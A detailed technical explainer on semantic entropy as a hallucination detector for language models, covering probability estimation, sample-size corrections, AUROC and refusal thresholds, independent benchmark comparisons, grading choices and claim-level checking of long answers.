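The program should add the probability of each distinct wording only once. Adding one term per sample gives common answers too much weight, because their higher probabilities are also added more times. Suppose that ten samples contain "Paris" five times, "It's Paris" four times and "London" once, with the probabilities from the example above. With one term per sample, the Paris cluster gets 5 × 0.5 + 4 × 0.4 = 4.1 and the London cluster gets 0.1. When these totals are rescaled to add up to 1, London's share is 2.4 percent instead of 10, and the entropy is 0.11 instead of 0.33. Aichberger and colleagues write the 2023 estimate of cluster probability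 with one term per sample, but in their own version they divide each term by the share of samples with that exact wording, which cancels the repeats.

The distinct wordings in a sample also rarely account for all of the model's probability. Suppose the sampled wordings add up to 0.45 for Paris and 0.05 for London, and the other half of the probability belongs to wordings that were not sampled. The program can rescale the two numbers to 0.9 and 0.1 before taking logarithms, which gives 0.33. OATML's formula, read literally, takes the logarithms of the raw sums and divides by their total, 0.5, afterwards, which gives 1.02. The two results always differ by the negative logarithm of the total, here −log 0.5 = 0.69.

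Rescaling afterwards therefore adds a penalty when the samples cover little of the model's probability. Aichberger and colleagues found that this improved their results for every method that estimates semantic entropy. A likely reason is that a model with no firm answer spreads its probability over many texts. But the penalty also brings back some of the uncertainty about wording that semantic entropy is supposed to remove. If all the samples are paraphrases of one answer, rescaling first gives zero, but rescaling afterwards gives a positive score whenever the model could have produced other paraphrases.

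Another way to estimate a cluster's probability is to take the share of samples that fall in it, ignoring token probabilities. Aichberger and colleagues compared the two approaches in a simulation with only four possible answers in two clusters. Adding up the answers' probabilities was more biased when there were few samples, but its variance fell much faster as the number of samples grew. The sum is exact once all four answers have appeared, while the share keeps fluctuating. Full sentences have too many possible wordings for the samples to include them all, so this advantage probably shrinks as answers get longer.

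### Counting the answers instead

Discrete semantic entropy is the version that uses only the share of samples in each cluster. If *n*ₖ of the *N* answers are in cluster *k*, the formula is:

*SE*(*x*) ≈ −Σ (*n*ₖ/*N*) log (*n*ₖ/*N*)

Suppose that ten answers split into clusters of six, three and one. The three terms are 0.6 × 0.511 = 0.306, 0.3 × 1.204 = 0.361 and 0.1 × 2.303 = 0.230, so the score is 0.90 nats. The maximum is log 10 = 2.30, when all ten differ. With five answers, the maximum is only 1.61, so scores from different sample sizes are not directly comparable. (The formula that Kossen and colleagues print for the shares divides by the number of clusters. It should divide by the number of answers, as their description of it in words does.)

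The discrete version is the only option when a model's provider does not reveal token probabilities, and commercial services don't always supply them (McCabe, Melamed and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*). Kossen and colleagues used the discrete version even though they could read every token probability in the open models they studied, because it performs well and avoids the problems of comparing answers of different lengths.

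Counting the sampled answers in each cluster loses very little compared with using token probabilities. McCabe and colleagues compared the two methods on four question sets, using five openly available models with between 3.8 and 12 billion parameters. On average, between 0.1 and 5.3 percent of the probability would have to move from one meaning to another to make the two estimates equal. The two versions of semantic entropy also ranked about the same at detecting wrong answers.

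Token probabilities help when a very rare meaning appears in a small sample. If a model gives some answer one time in a thousand and it appears once among ten samples, counting gives it a share of 10 percent. Adding up probabilities gives it about 0.1 percent, provided the other samples cover most of the model's probability.

### Answers of different lengths

Each extra token multiplies an answer's probability by a number below 1, so long answers have much lower probabilities than short ones. If every token has a probability of 0.8, a two-token answer has a probability of 0.64 and a ten-token answer 0.11. If those two answers differ in meaning and are the only samples, rescaling their probabilities to sum to 1 gives 0.86 and 0.14, with an entropy of 0.41.

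The short answer is more probable than the long one as an exact string. But a meaning expressed in ten tokens can usually be phrased in many other ways that are missing from the sample. Adding up the probabilities of only the sampled wordings therefore tends to underestimate the probability of clusters that contain long answers.

Length normalisation is a rough way to correct for this. The program divides the logarithm of the answer's probability by the number of tokens, *n*, before converting it back:

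*p̄*(*s* | *x*) = exp((1/*n*) log *p*(*s* | *x*))

Normalising by length gives the geometric mean of the token probabilities. In the example, it is 0.8 for both answers, so they get equal shares and the entropy is 0.69. OATML normalises by length in its recommended procedure. The length-normalised values are not probabilities and can add up to more than 1, so the program should rescale the cluster totals before computing the entropy.

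Kuhn and colleagues interpret length normalisation as assuming that the uncertainty of an answer doesn't depend on its length. They say this is sometimes roughly true. But when the right answer is usually a word or two, as in TriviaQA, a long reply may well indicate that the model is unsure, and normalising removes that signal. They found normalising made a large difference on CoQA, which mixes short and long answers, and none on TriviaQA. They also note that it works well in practice but has little theoretical justification.

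Aichberger and colleagues report the AUROC of naive entropy with and without normalisation for the same four OPT models. Normalisation raised AUROC by 0.024 to 0.034 on CoQA but lowered it by 0.013 to 0.018 on TriviaQA and by 0.036 to 0.078 on TruthfulQA. On TruthfulQA, however, naive entropy was close to guessing for three of the four models. Long answers alone are therefore not enough reason to normalise. Normalisation seems most useful when answers to the same question vary in length for reasons unrelated to whether the model knows the answer.

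Normalisation also leaves a related problem unsolved. Kuhn and colleagues point out that some words in an answer matter more than others, and that semantic entropy still gives too much weight to the unimportant ones. An unusual but harmless phrase lowers an answer's probability just as a doubtful name does. The discrete version avoids both problems because it counts each answer once, regardless of its length or wording.

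### What a small sample misses

A small sample tends to make the entropy look lower than it is. If a meaning has a probability of 0.1, the chance that ten samples all miss it is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent. If there is only one other possible meaning, all ten answers then agree and the discrete score is zero, although the true entropy is 0.33. With five samples, this happens 59 percent of the time.

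The score is too high when a rare meaning turns up too often in the sample, but on average it is too low. For a model that gives two meanings with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the true entropy is 0.33, but the discrete score averages 0.27 with ten answers and 0.22 with five. The error is larger when the model has many possible meanings to choose from. If it chooses evenly among 20, the true entropy is 3.00, but ten answers can't give a score above 2.30.

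McCabe and colleagues measured this effect by drawing 100 answers to each question, computing semantic entropy from the token probabilities, and treating the result as the true value. Discrete scores from typical sample sizes were too low on average. So were scores from small samples that used token probabilities, because a meaning that never appears in the sample adds nothing to either score. The reference value must also be slightly low for the same reason. They defend it by showing that, well before they reached 100 answers, each additional group of ten changed the results very little.

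### Correcting for unseen meanings

Ecologists have the same problem when they count species. If they find many species only once, they have probably missed others. McCabe and colleagues apply this reasoning to meanings. They start with the Good–Turing estimate of the sample's coverage, 1 − *f*₁/*N*, where *f*₁ is the number of clusters with only one answer. Dividing the number of clusters found by this coverage gives an estimate of how many meanings the model has in total.

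In the split of six, three and one, one of the ten answers is alone in its cluster, so the coverage is 0.9 and the estimated number of meanings is 3/0.9 = 3.3. If the ten answers had formed clusters of four, two, one, one, one and one, the coverage would be 0.6 and the estimate would be 6/0.6 = 10 meanings, four more than the sample contains.

A formula by the statisticians Chao and Shen then uses the coverage to correct the entropy. It makes two changes to the discrete version:

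1. It multiplies each cluster's share by the coverage, which leaves room for meanings that the sample missed. The shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 become 0.54, 0.27 and 0.09.
2. It divides each cluster's contribution to the entropy by the chance that a meaning with that share would appear in the sample at all. For a share of 0.09 and ten answers, the chance is 61 percent, so the contribution rises from 0.22 to 0.35.

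The corrected entropy is 1.06, compared with 0.90 before.

The Good–Turing estimate fails when every answer is in its own cluster, because the coverage is then zero. McCabe and colleagues therefore combine it with the spectral estimate, a measure from earlier work that replaces the clusters with an entailment model's probabilities that each answer entails each of the others. The answers are points in a network, with stronger links between answers that are more likely to entail each other. The spectral estimate is roughly the number of separate groups in this network, though it need not be a whole number. Their hybrid estimate is the larger of the two estimates, or the spectral estimate alone when every answer is in its own cluster.

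With ten answers per question, the hybrid correction came closer than the uncorrected score to the 100-answer reference for all 20 combinations of model and question set. The improvement was largest on BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions with up to 15 accepted answers each, where the correction cut the mean squared error by more than half for every model.

The correction can also overshoot. For three questions, one of the models gave a second meaning extremely rarely, but that meaning appeared among the first ten answers, and the corrected score was about ten times too high. A wrong split by the judge is likely to inflate the score in a similar way, because a paraphrase left in its own cluster looks like a rare meaning. For example, if the lone answer in the split of six, three and one really belongs with the six, the sample's score should be 0.61. The split raises it to 0.90, and the correction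 raises it to 1.06. McCabe and colleagues acknowledge that wrong splits push the score up, which partly offsets the small-sample bias, but they did not test their correction with different ways of clustering. Another option is to estimate the entropy with Bayesian methods, which also aim to reduce the number of samples.

A more accurate entropy estimate is not necessarily much better at finding wrong answers. If every score were too low by the same proportion, the questions would keep the same order and AUROC would not change. McCabe and colleagues ranked 11 methods by how often each beat the others in AUROC, with a range for each rank to allow for chance. The corrected entropy ranked fourth or fifth, while the discrete version and the version with token probabilities both ranked between seventh and eleventh. Naive entropy ranked third or fourth, ahead of every version of semantic entropy,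 which contradicts the 2023 results. The models had answered in single sentences, where grouping by meaning should help most, so the ranking gives reason to doubt that semantic entropy always beats naive entropy.

### Counting meanings without an entropy

Some of the best methods in that ranking don't compute the entropy and only estimate how many distinct meanings the model's answers can have. One of them, the spectral estimate, had the top range, first to third, along with Kernel Language Entropy, which replaces clusters with graded similarities. Another, the hybrid estimate, ranked between first and fourth.

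Counting the clusters in the sample did poorly, ranking between seventh and eleventh. When Kuhn and colleagues tried it in 2023, it gave an AUROC of 0.79 on TriviaQA and 0.66 on CoQA, compared with 0.83 and 0.77 for semantic entropy. A count ignores the sizes of the clusters, so a split of nine answers and one scores the same as a split of five and five, although the second is much stronger evidence that the model is guessing.

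The Good–Turing estimate on its own did no better than the plain count, which casts some doubt on unseen meanings as the explanation for the improvement. It gives 2.2 meanings for a split of nine and one and 2.0 for a split of five and five, so it wrongly ranks the even split as less uncertain. The spectral estimate does not account for unseen meanings, yet it performed best or nearly best. Its advantage may come from using graded entailment probabilities instead of yes-or-no matches, so that a doubtful match between two answers changes the result only slightly. McCabe and colleagues did not separate these two explanations. They also tested only fairly small models, and they say computing limits kept them from testing any above 12 billion parameters.

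### What the number does not mean

A score of 0.90 does not mean a 90 percent chance that the answer is wrong, and scores, unlike probabilities, can exceed 1. In the split of six, three and one, the same 0.90 applies to both the majority answer and the answer that came up once, although the majority answer is more likely to be right.

The share of the largest cluster is not the probability that its answer is right either. Aichberger and colleagues describe semantic entropy as the part of a model's uncertainty that comes from the spread of its own answers. It leaves out uncertainty about the model itself, meaning whether other models that fit the training data equally well would answer differently. They consider this uncertainty especially hard to estimate for models with billions of parameters.

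Kuhn and colleagues evaluated semantic entropy with AUROC, which depends only on the order of the scores. Checking whether the model's probabilities match how often it is right would require the total probability of every possible wording of the right answer, which they say is impossible to calculate for free text. Converting a score into an error rate requires grading a set of the model's answers and measuring how often it was wrong at each level of the score.

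## Testing the score and setting a threshold

Testing the score requires a set of questions with known answers. The model answers each question, the program computes semantic entropy from the extra samples, and a grader marks each answer right or wrong against the key. The detector never uses the key, so comparing its scores with the grades shows how well it would do on similar questions whose answers nobody has graded. OATML summarises this comparison with two numbers, AUROC and AURAC.

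### AUROC

To calculate AUROC, the tester pairs every wrong answer with every right answer and finds the share of pairs in which the wrong answer has the higher score, counting each tie as half a pair. Suppose a model gives two wrong answers, with scores of 0.95 and 0, and three right ones, with scores of 0, 0 and 0.50. The first wrong answer has the higher score in all three of its pairs. The second ties in two pairs and has the lower score in one. The two ties add 1 to the first answer's 3, so the AUROC is 4/6, or 0.67. Ties are common in practice because, with five samples, the discrete score can take only seven values.

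Kuhn and colleagues define AUROC backwards, as the probability that a random correct answer has a higher uncertainty score than a random incorrect one. By that definition, a good detector would score close to 0, so the 0.83 they report for their own method makes sense only if they computed AUROC in the usual direction.

AUROC does not depend on how many of the answers are wrong, because each comparison uses one wrong answer and one right one. A detector can have the same AUROC on a set where the model is 95 percent accurate and on one where it is 30 percent accurate. This makes AUROC useful for comparing detectors, but users can't predict from it how accurate a system will be once it starts refusing questions.

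### Refusing the most uncertain questions

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 700 right. The system then refuses the 200 questions with the highest semantic entropy, 150 of which the model got wrong. Of the remaining 800 answers, 650 are right, which is 81 percent. The table compares this with refusing 200 questions at random and with a perfect detector.

| How the system picks 200 questions to refuse | Wrong answers withheld | Right answers withheld | Accuracy on the other 800 |
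|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 60 | 140 | 70% |
| Highest semantic entropy | 150 | 50 | 81% |
| Perfect detector | 200 | 0 | 87.5% |

Suppose the system also refuses the next 100 most uncertain questions, 40 of which it would have answered wrongly. This raises accuracy to 84 percent but also withholds 60 right answers. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong answer does compared with withholding a right one. If it does twice as much, the system should refuse any group of questions in which more than a third of the answers are wrong, including these 100.

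AURAC summarises all possible cut-offs in one number, the average accuracy over all levels of refusal. To calculate it, the tester plots accuracy on the questions still answered against the share refused, from none to nearly all, and measures the area under the curve. OATML describes AURAC as how much accuracy improves when a system rejects the most uncertain questions, but the score also depends on the model's accuracy before any refusals.

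A detector that scores answers at random leaves accuracy unchanged on average, so its AURAC equals the model's accuracy. The highest possible AURAC for a model with accuracy *a* is *a*(1 − log *a*), so a perfect detector gets 0.95 on a model that is right 70 percent of the time. A random detector also gets 0.95, on average, on a model that is right 95 percent of the time. AURAC is therefore a fair way to compare detectors on the same answers, but not across models or question sets.

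### Choosing the threshold on similar data

A threshold that works on one set of questions can fail on another, even if the detector works equally well on both. In the example above, the system refused half of the wrong answers (150 of 300) and 7 percent of the right ones (50 of 700). The next table applies the same two rates to sets of 1,000 questions that are easier or harder for the model.

| Accuracy before refusing | Questions refused | Refused answers that were right | Accuracy after refusing |
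|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 93 | 73% | 97% |
| 70% | 200 | 25% | 81% |
| 30% | 371 | 6% | 44% |

Nearly three in four refusals on the easy questions are unnecessary, and most of the answers the system still gives on the hard ones are wrong. The two rates will usually change as well, because the scores depend on the number of samples, the temperature, the judge that groups the answers, and how many right answers each question has. A developer should therefore set the threshold using the deployed system's settings and the kind of questions it will receive.

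*HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) tested how well thresholds chosen on one question set work on others, using six detectors and four small open models. The models got 93 percent of answers wrong on TruthfulQA, 74 percent on Natural Questions (real Google searches) and 2.5 percent on ARC-Challenge (school science questions). Cherif chose thresholds on each set to maximise F1, which combines the share of flagged answers that are wrong with the share of wrong answers that are flagged. Averaged over the six detectors, thresholds from TruthfulQA or Natural Questions gave an F1 of 0.82 to 0.85 on those two sets and 0.06 on ARC-Challenge.

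These figures mostly reflect the error rates. Flagging every answer would give F1 scores of 0.96 on TruthfulQA, 0.85 on Natural Questions and 0.05 on ARC-Challenge, so the thresholds did little or no better than that. If nearly all of a model's answers are wrong, the threshold with the best F1 flags nearly everything, and that threshold is useless on questions the model usually gets right.

With few samples, the entropy can take only a few values, so different thresholds can give identical results. In *When Models Hesitate*, Arana, Carandang and colleagues (2026) drew five answers to each of 130 prompts from four commercial models and computed the entropy of the final answers. Refusing whenever the entropy exceeded a threshold gave 90.5 percent accuracy on the 81 percent of cases the system still answered, compared with about 81 percent accuracy with no refusals. Every threshold from 0 to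 0.5 gave the same result, and they conclude that the policy needs no careful tuning in this range. However, the lowest possible entropy above zero, from a split of four and one, is just above 0.5, so all these thresholds apply the same rule of refusing unless all five answers agree.

That simple rule worked well in their data. The model was wrong in 40 of 421 cases (9.5 percent) when all five answers agreed, and its most common answer was wrong in 61 of 99 cases (62 percent) when they did not. No threshold can catch those 40 errors, because the model gave the same wrong answer in all five samples.

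A developer also needs enough graded questions to measure accuracy precisely. If a system answers 160 test questions, not counting those it refuses, and gets 81 percent right, the 95 percent margin of error is about 6 percentage points. With 800 answers, it is just under 3 points. The developer should choose the threshold on one part of the graded set and measure accuracy on the rest, because the threshold that scores best on a small set does so partly by chance.

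### The Oxford team's own results

The 2023 experiment used OPT models with 2.7, 6.7, 13 and 30 billion parameters, and the main results come from the largest. Kuhn and colleagues asked about 8,000 questions from each of TriviaQA and CoQA. The 30-billion-parameter model got 51 percent right on TriviaQA and 82 percent on CoQA. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.83 on TriviaQA and 0.77 on CoQA. Kuhn and colleagues attribute this to the model giving answers with more distinct meanings on questions it got wrong than on questions it got right (3.89 against 1.89 on TriviaQA).

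They compared semantic entropy with several baselines on the same questions:

- Naive entropy, with and without length normalisation. The normalised version scored 0.80 on TriviaQA and 0.75 on CoQA.
- Lexical similarity, which measures how many words the sampled answers share.
- P(True), which shows the model its own sampled answers, asks whether a proposed answer is true, and uses the probability that the model gives to "True".
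- The difference in probability between the model's two most likely answers. In a first test with the 13-billion-parameter model on CoQA, this scored 0.54, which is barely better than guessing.

Semantic entropy's lead over normalised naive entropy was only about 0.03 on TriviaQA and 0.01 on CoQA. The lead grew with model size and the number of samples, but normalised entropy did better on CoQA at high temperatures. P(True) did much worse than semantic entropy, but this was not a full test of it, because the earlier work that introduced P(True) used a 52-billion-parameter model and 20 examples in the prompt, while Kuhn and colleagues were limited to 30 billion parameters and ten examples.

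These numbers are now mainly of historical interest, because the 2023 code averaged over clusters and had tokenizer bugs that, according to OATML, lowered the results. The method's true AUROC on these models was probably higher than 0.83 and 0.77. Its true lead is harder to estimate, because OATML does not say whether the bugs affected the baselines too.

The team tested GPT-4, LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral in the 2024 work, including versions with and without instruction tuning (further training to follow requests). The questions ranged from real search queries to mathematics and biology. OATML reports that semantic entropy had better AUROC and AURAC than all the baselines across a range of datasets and models. Its post doesn't give the scores or show how large the lead was.

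### Independent comparisons

Other researchers have had mixed results. In the broadest comparison, OpenHalDet, Li and colleagues tested 16 detectors on 17 datasets with four open models. They drew five samples per question at a temperature of 1, gave every sampling-based detector the same samples, and had GPT-4o-mini grade the answers. The table shows AUROC averaged over eight question-answering datasets.

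| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.625 | 0.660 | 0.590 | 0.587 |
| Lexical similarity between samples | 0.657 | 0.710 | 0.595 | 0.609 |
| Perplexity (how improbable the answer's tokens were) | 0.760 | 0.712 | 0.666 | 0.672 |
| Model's probability that its own answer is false | 0.716 | 0.685 | 0.769 | 0.739 |

Semantic entropy did worse than comparing the words in the samples, the approach it was meant to improve on. Of the five methods that use token probabilities, it had the lowest average on all four models. SAPLMA, a classifier trained on hidden states, beat all five on every model, though several other methods based on internal states did not. On mathematics, semantic entropy's AUROC was 0.51 with the Llama models and 0.58 and 0.62 with the Qwen models. Part of the reason may be that two of the eight datasets are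 multiple-choice, where grouping answers by meaning adds little, though this would explain only a tie with the simpler methods and not a worse result.

Cherif reports an even worse result for four models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, which gave 600 answers to 150 questions. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.473, which became 0.527 after he reversed the scores. Someone using the method without an answer key would not know to reverse them. Asking a model to rate its own claims did best, with an AUROC of 0.688.

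His explanation is that small models converge on common misconceptions when they are wrong. The results for separate question sets don't support this very well. On TruthfulQA, whose questions are designed to elicit misconceptions, the original scores tended to be slightly higher for wrong answers, with an AUROC of about 0.55. The clearest reversal was on ARC-Challenge, where the AUROC was 0.30, but only 5 of the 200 answers were wrong. The combined AUROC is also hard to interpret. About 87 percent of the pairs behind it compare a wrong answer from one question set with a right answer from another, so it mainly measures whether scores were higher on the harder sets.

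Arana and colleagues compared semantic entropy with what they call answer instability, the entropy of the final answers with no grouping by meaning. They tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 on 50 school mathematics problems, 50 multiple-choice questions and 30 instructions with a constraint, such as writing a sentence about the weather without digits. Across the four models, the AUROC ranged from 0.64 to 0.80 for instability and from 0.61 to 0.80 for semantic entropy.

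They conclude that grouping by meaning adds no measurable benefit when answers are structured. This is close to true by construction, because they grouped answers for semantic entropy by exact matching and acknowledge that this makes the two measures functionally equivalent. The finding is still useful for numerical and multiple-choice answers, which don't need an entailment model, but it provides no evidence about free text.

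Instability had its highest AUROC, 0.96, on the constraint prompts, compared with 0.68 on mathematics and 0.66 on multiple choice. For the constraint prompts, though, the program recorded only whether each output obeyed the constraint, and it used the same check to decide whether the output was right. Anyone who can run that check can grade the output directly, without an uncertainty score.

Other tests were more favourable. In *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026), semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.884 on TriviaQA with Llama 3.2 3B, against 0.664 for a score based on the probability of the answer's tokens. It scored lower on biomedical questions (0.737) and medical ones (0.688), where the simpler score did just as well on the medical questions. In *Does the Ranking Hold?* (2026), the results depended heavily on the model. Semantic entropy ranked last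 of four detectors on TriviaQA with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model (0.691) and first with a Qwen model of the same size (0.892).

The version of semantic entropy matters too. *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (2026) reports that, for one of the models tested, the discrete version had a higher AUROC than the version with token probabilities on all eight question sets, by between 0.01 and 0.14. The discrete version's AUROC still ranged from 0.53 on mathematics problems to 0.76 on TriviaQA. Trivia questions seem to suit the method, so a result from TriviaQA alone probably overstates how well it will do elsewhere.

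No published work appears to test semantic entropy on frontier models released in 2026. The newest models in these comparisons are Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, dated September and October 2025 in their version names. Stronger models are harder to test because they make fewer mistakes on standard questions. GPT-4o made so few errors on Arana and colleagues' prompts that the 95 percent confidence interval for the detector's AUROC ran from 0.51 to 0.77, or from barely better than chance to fairly good.

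### How the grading changes the ranking

All of these results depend on a person or program to judge which answers were right. Many studies use ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that an answer shares with the reference answer, in the same order but not necessarily side by side. Kuhn and colleagues counted an answer as right if its ROUGE-L score was above 0.3.

ROUGE-L can reject correct answers and accept wrong ones. Suppose the reference answer is "Paris" and the model replies "The capital of France is Paris". The one shared word is all of the reference but only a sixth of the reply, so the combined score is 0.29 and the correct answer fails. If the reference is "She was born in Warsaw" and the model replies "She was born in Paris", four of the five words match, so the score is 0.8 and the wrong answer passes.

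Kuhn and colleagues checked 200 answers by hand and found that the automatic grades were 96 percent accurate on TriviaQA and 89 percent on CoQA. They also tried stricter grading rules. Requiring an exact match on TriviaQA cut the model's measured accuracy from 51 to 39 percent but left the AUROC of semantic entropy at 0.83. On CoQA, where answers vary more in length, exact matching cut the AUROC from 0.77 to 0.67 and almost eliminated semantic entropy's lead over normalised entropy. They concluded that the choice of rule has little effect, except for exact matching on CoQA. That was reasonable for short answers from models that had examples to imitate, but it does not hold for the longer answers of chat models.

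*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) graded the same answers separately with ROUGE-L and GPT-4o-mini. It tested Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on three question sets, with ten samples per question. The table shows the AUROC of six detectors for Mistral on NQ-Open, a set of real search queries. EigenScore, eRank and LogDet use the model's internal representations.

| Detector | Graded by ROUGE-L | Graded by GPT-4o-mini |
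|---|---|---|
| eRank | 0.925 | 0.678 |
| EigenScore | 0.873 | 0.669 |
| Perplexity | 0.852 | 0.584 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.836 | 0.729 |
| Length-normalised entropy | 0.718 | 0.645 |
| LogDet | 0.628 | 0.508 |

Semantic entropy moves from fourth place to first, although the scores it gives the answers do not change. Across the six combinations of model and question set, it ranked first in only one under ROUGE-L but in all six under the model judge. Every detector in the table looked worse under the better grading. The paper reports a 45.9 percent fall for perplexity, but that figure divides the drop by the lower score. Measured from the original 0.852, the fall is 31 percent.

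Three people also graded 200 of Mistral's answers. GPT-4o-mini's agreement with them was 0.72, while ROUGE-L's was 0.14. The sample deliberately included answers on which the two methods disagreed, so ROUGE-L would probably do better on ordinary answers, but the study still gives good reason to prefer the model judge.

In the paper, perplexity slightly outperformed semantic entropy on Llama, at 0.784 to 0.773, when the prompt included five example answers. The researchers also found that simple statistics, such as the mean and standard deviation of answer length, could match or beat semantic entropy. Evaluations of semantic entropy should therefore include answer length as a baseline, because clustering is unnecessary if length does equally well.

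Random grading mistakes distort a ranking of detectors much less than systematic ones do. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025) points out that, with enough questions, random grading errors affect all detectors equally. For example, if a random 10 percent of the answers graded wrong are really right, and a random 10 percent of those graded right are really wrong, an AUROC of 0.80 becomes 0.74 and one of 0.70 becomes 0.66. Both scores move towards 0.5 but stay in the same order.

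Systematic grading mistakes can change how detectors rank. If the grader tends to mark long answers wrong, a detector that gives long answers higher scores will look better than it is. The same paper shows that someone promoting a particular detector could pick a grading rule that puts it in the top three more often. The rules in common use vary enough to allow this. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) lists published detector studies that set the ROUGE-L cut-off at 0.3 and others that set it at 0.5.

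A language model used as the judge still needs a standard for what counts as right. Valjakka and colleagues distinguish two. Reference faithfulness counts an answer as wrong if any part of it goes beyond the reference answer. Factual correctness counts it as wrong only if it contradicts the reference or contains a false specific claim. For example, suppose a model is asked where Marie Curie was born and replies "Warsaw, which was then in the Russian Empire", while the reference answer is "Warsaw". The reply is factually correct because the addition is true, but it fails the faithfulness standard.

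To see how much this matters, they collected 900 human-graded answers from three models and compared them with automatic grades. The automatic methods agreed with a human grader much less than two human graders agreed with each other, and many erred mostly in one direction. For most combinations of judge and answering model, changing the prompt from the faithfulness standard to the factual one brought the grades closer to the human ones. They did not test how the grades affect the ranking of detectors. But a faithfulness judge would probably make semantic entropy look worse on full sentences, because a model that consistently gives a correct, detailed answer would get a low entropy score but a failing grade.

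They also classify the 2024 *Nature* evaluation of sentence-length answers as a faithfulness test, because GPT-4 judged only whether each answer meant the same as the expected one.

Differences in grading do not explain all the conflicting results. Li and colleagues and *The Illusion of Progress* both used GPT-4o-mini as the judge and tested Llama-3.1-8B, yet semantic entropy did clearly worse than perplexity in the first study and better in the second. The studies used different question sets and numbers of samples, and *The Illusion of Progress* counted refusals as wrong answers, while Li and colleagues excluded them. Semantic entropy is high when a model sometimes guesses and sometimes declines to answer the same question, so counting refusals as errors probably helps the method. A developer who wants to catch false statements, and doesn't mind the model admitting ignorance, should leave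 refusals out of the test.

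## Checking individual claims in long answers

The tests described so far gave each question one score, which works for short answers. In *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2025) contrast "Who is the author of the novel 1984?", which needs one sentence, with "Who is George Orwell?", which needs several claims. They call a single score for the longer answer impractical and undesirable because it can't show which claims are wrong.

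Most long answers contain both true and false claims. Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, asked five models to write biographies and had another model check them against Wikipedia. Depending on the model, 65 to 79 percent of the individual claims were correct, but only 35 to 53 percent of the sentences were.

Grouping whole answers by meaning doesn't work well when the answers are long. One accurate biography of Orwell might mention his schooling and another his wartime job at the BBC. Neither entails the other, so the two-way entailment test puts them in different clusters. Five long samples will usually form five clusters and get the maximum score of 1.61, whether or not the model knows the subject. Bouchard and colleagues found that semantic entropy over whole biographies still correlated with the share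 of correct claims, at 0.31 to 0.47 depending on the model. When they scored each claim separately and averaged the results, their most robust method reached 0.56 to 0.73.

### The 2024 scheme

OATML summarises its 2024 scheme for long answers as extracting claims, generating questions that might have led to them, and generating answers to those questions. Zhao, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *SeSE*, add how the scheme uses the original claim and combines the scores. The steps are:

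1. A language model splits the passage into separate factual claims.
2. For each claim, a language model writes one or more questions that the claim could answer.
3. The model that wrote the passage answers each question several times.
4. A program groups the answers by meaning, counting the original claim as one more answer, and computes the entropy. If a claim has several questions, the program averages their entropies.

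Suppose a model writes a biography containing the sentence "The botanist Elena Marsh was born in Dundee in 1874." (Marsh is invented.) The sentence makes three claims. The model answers one question about each claim five times, without seeing the biography, and the program computes the discrete score.

| Claim | Question | Fresh answers | Cluster sizes, with the claim | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
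| Marsh was a botanist | What was Elena Marsh's profession? | Botanist (5) | 6 | 0 |
| Marsh was born in Dundee | Where was the botanist Elena Marsh born? | Dundee (4), Aberdeen (1) | 5, 1 | 0.45 |
| Marsh was born in 1874 | In what year was the botanist Elena Marsh born? | 1874 (2), 1869, 1878, 1881 | 3, 1, 1, 1 | 1.24 |

The birth year is the claim most likely to be made up. If the answers to a second question about the year fell into clusters of two, two, one and one, their entropy would be 1.33, and the claim's score would be the average of the two entropies, 1.29. A system could then remove the year or look it up, and keep the rest of the sentence.

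Counting the original claim as an answer matters when the fresh answers contradict it. If all five gave 1869, their entropy would be zero, and 1874 would look safe. Adding the claim raises the score to 0.45. But Dundee, which four of the five fresh answers supported, gets the same score, even though five answers against a claim are much stronger evidence of an error than one. One of Bakman and colleagues' methods avoids this problem by giving a claim the highest possible uncertainty if the fresh answer doesn't match it. A program using semantic entropy could similarly flag any claim that falls outside the largest cluster.

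### How many model calls a passage needs

Bouchard and colleagues give a formula for the number of extra model calls. For *N* claims, *Q* questions per claim and *m* + 1 answers per question, it is:

calls = ((1 + *m*)*Q* + 1)*N* + 1

The experiments used one question per claim and six answers per question, an original and five samples. Each claim also needs one call to write its question, and splitting the passage into claims takes one more call, so a passage of 20 claims takes (6 + 1) × 20 + 1 = 141 calls. The example above generated only five new answers because it counted the claim itself as the sixth, which would reduce the total to 121.

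Bakman and colleagues found that averaging over five questions per claim improved results with only a few exceptions. With six answers to each question, checking 20 claims this way would take 621 calls, plus the judge's comparisons to group the answers. Grouping six answers takes 5 to 15 comparisons, so 20 claims with one question each need 100 to 300.

A simpler method, which Bouchard and colleagues call claim-response entailment, needs far fewer calls. It samples several additional full answers to the original prompt, then measures how strongly they entail each claim. For five additional answers and 20 claims, this takes six calls, including the one that splits the passage into claims, and 100 comparisons.

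The two methods differ less in computation than in number of calls, because answers to claim questions are short. Suppose a passage has 400 tokens, its list of claims has another 400, each question has 20 and each short answer has 10. The 141 calls then generate about 2,000 tokens, while the six calls of the simpler method generate about 2,400. The question method still processes many more prompts, especially if each prompt for writing a question includes the whole passage. Semantic entropy probes avoid most of this computation.

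### What can go wrong

Splitting a long answer into claims can still leave more than one fact in a claim. Fan, Duan and Xu (2026), in *IUQ*, give the example "Nobuhiro was born in 1976, in Osaka, Japan." A question about the year would leave the city unchecked, so they allow up to three questions per claim. Bakman and colleagues found that their model often left several claims in one sentence, so they split each result again.

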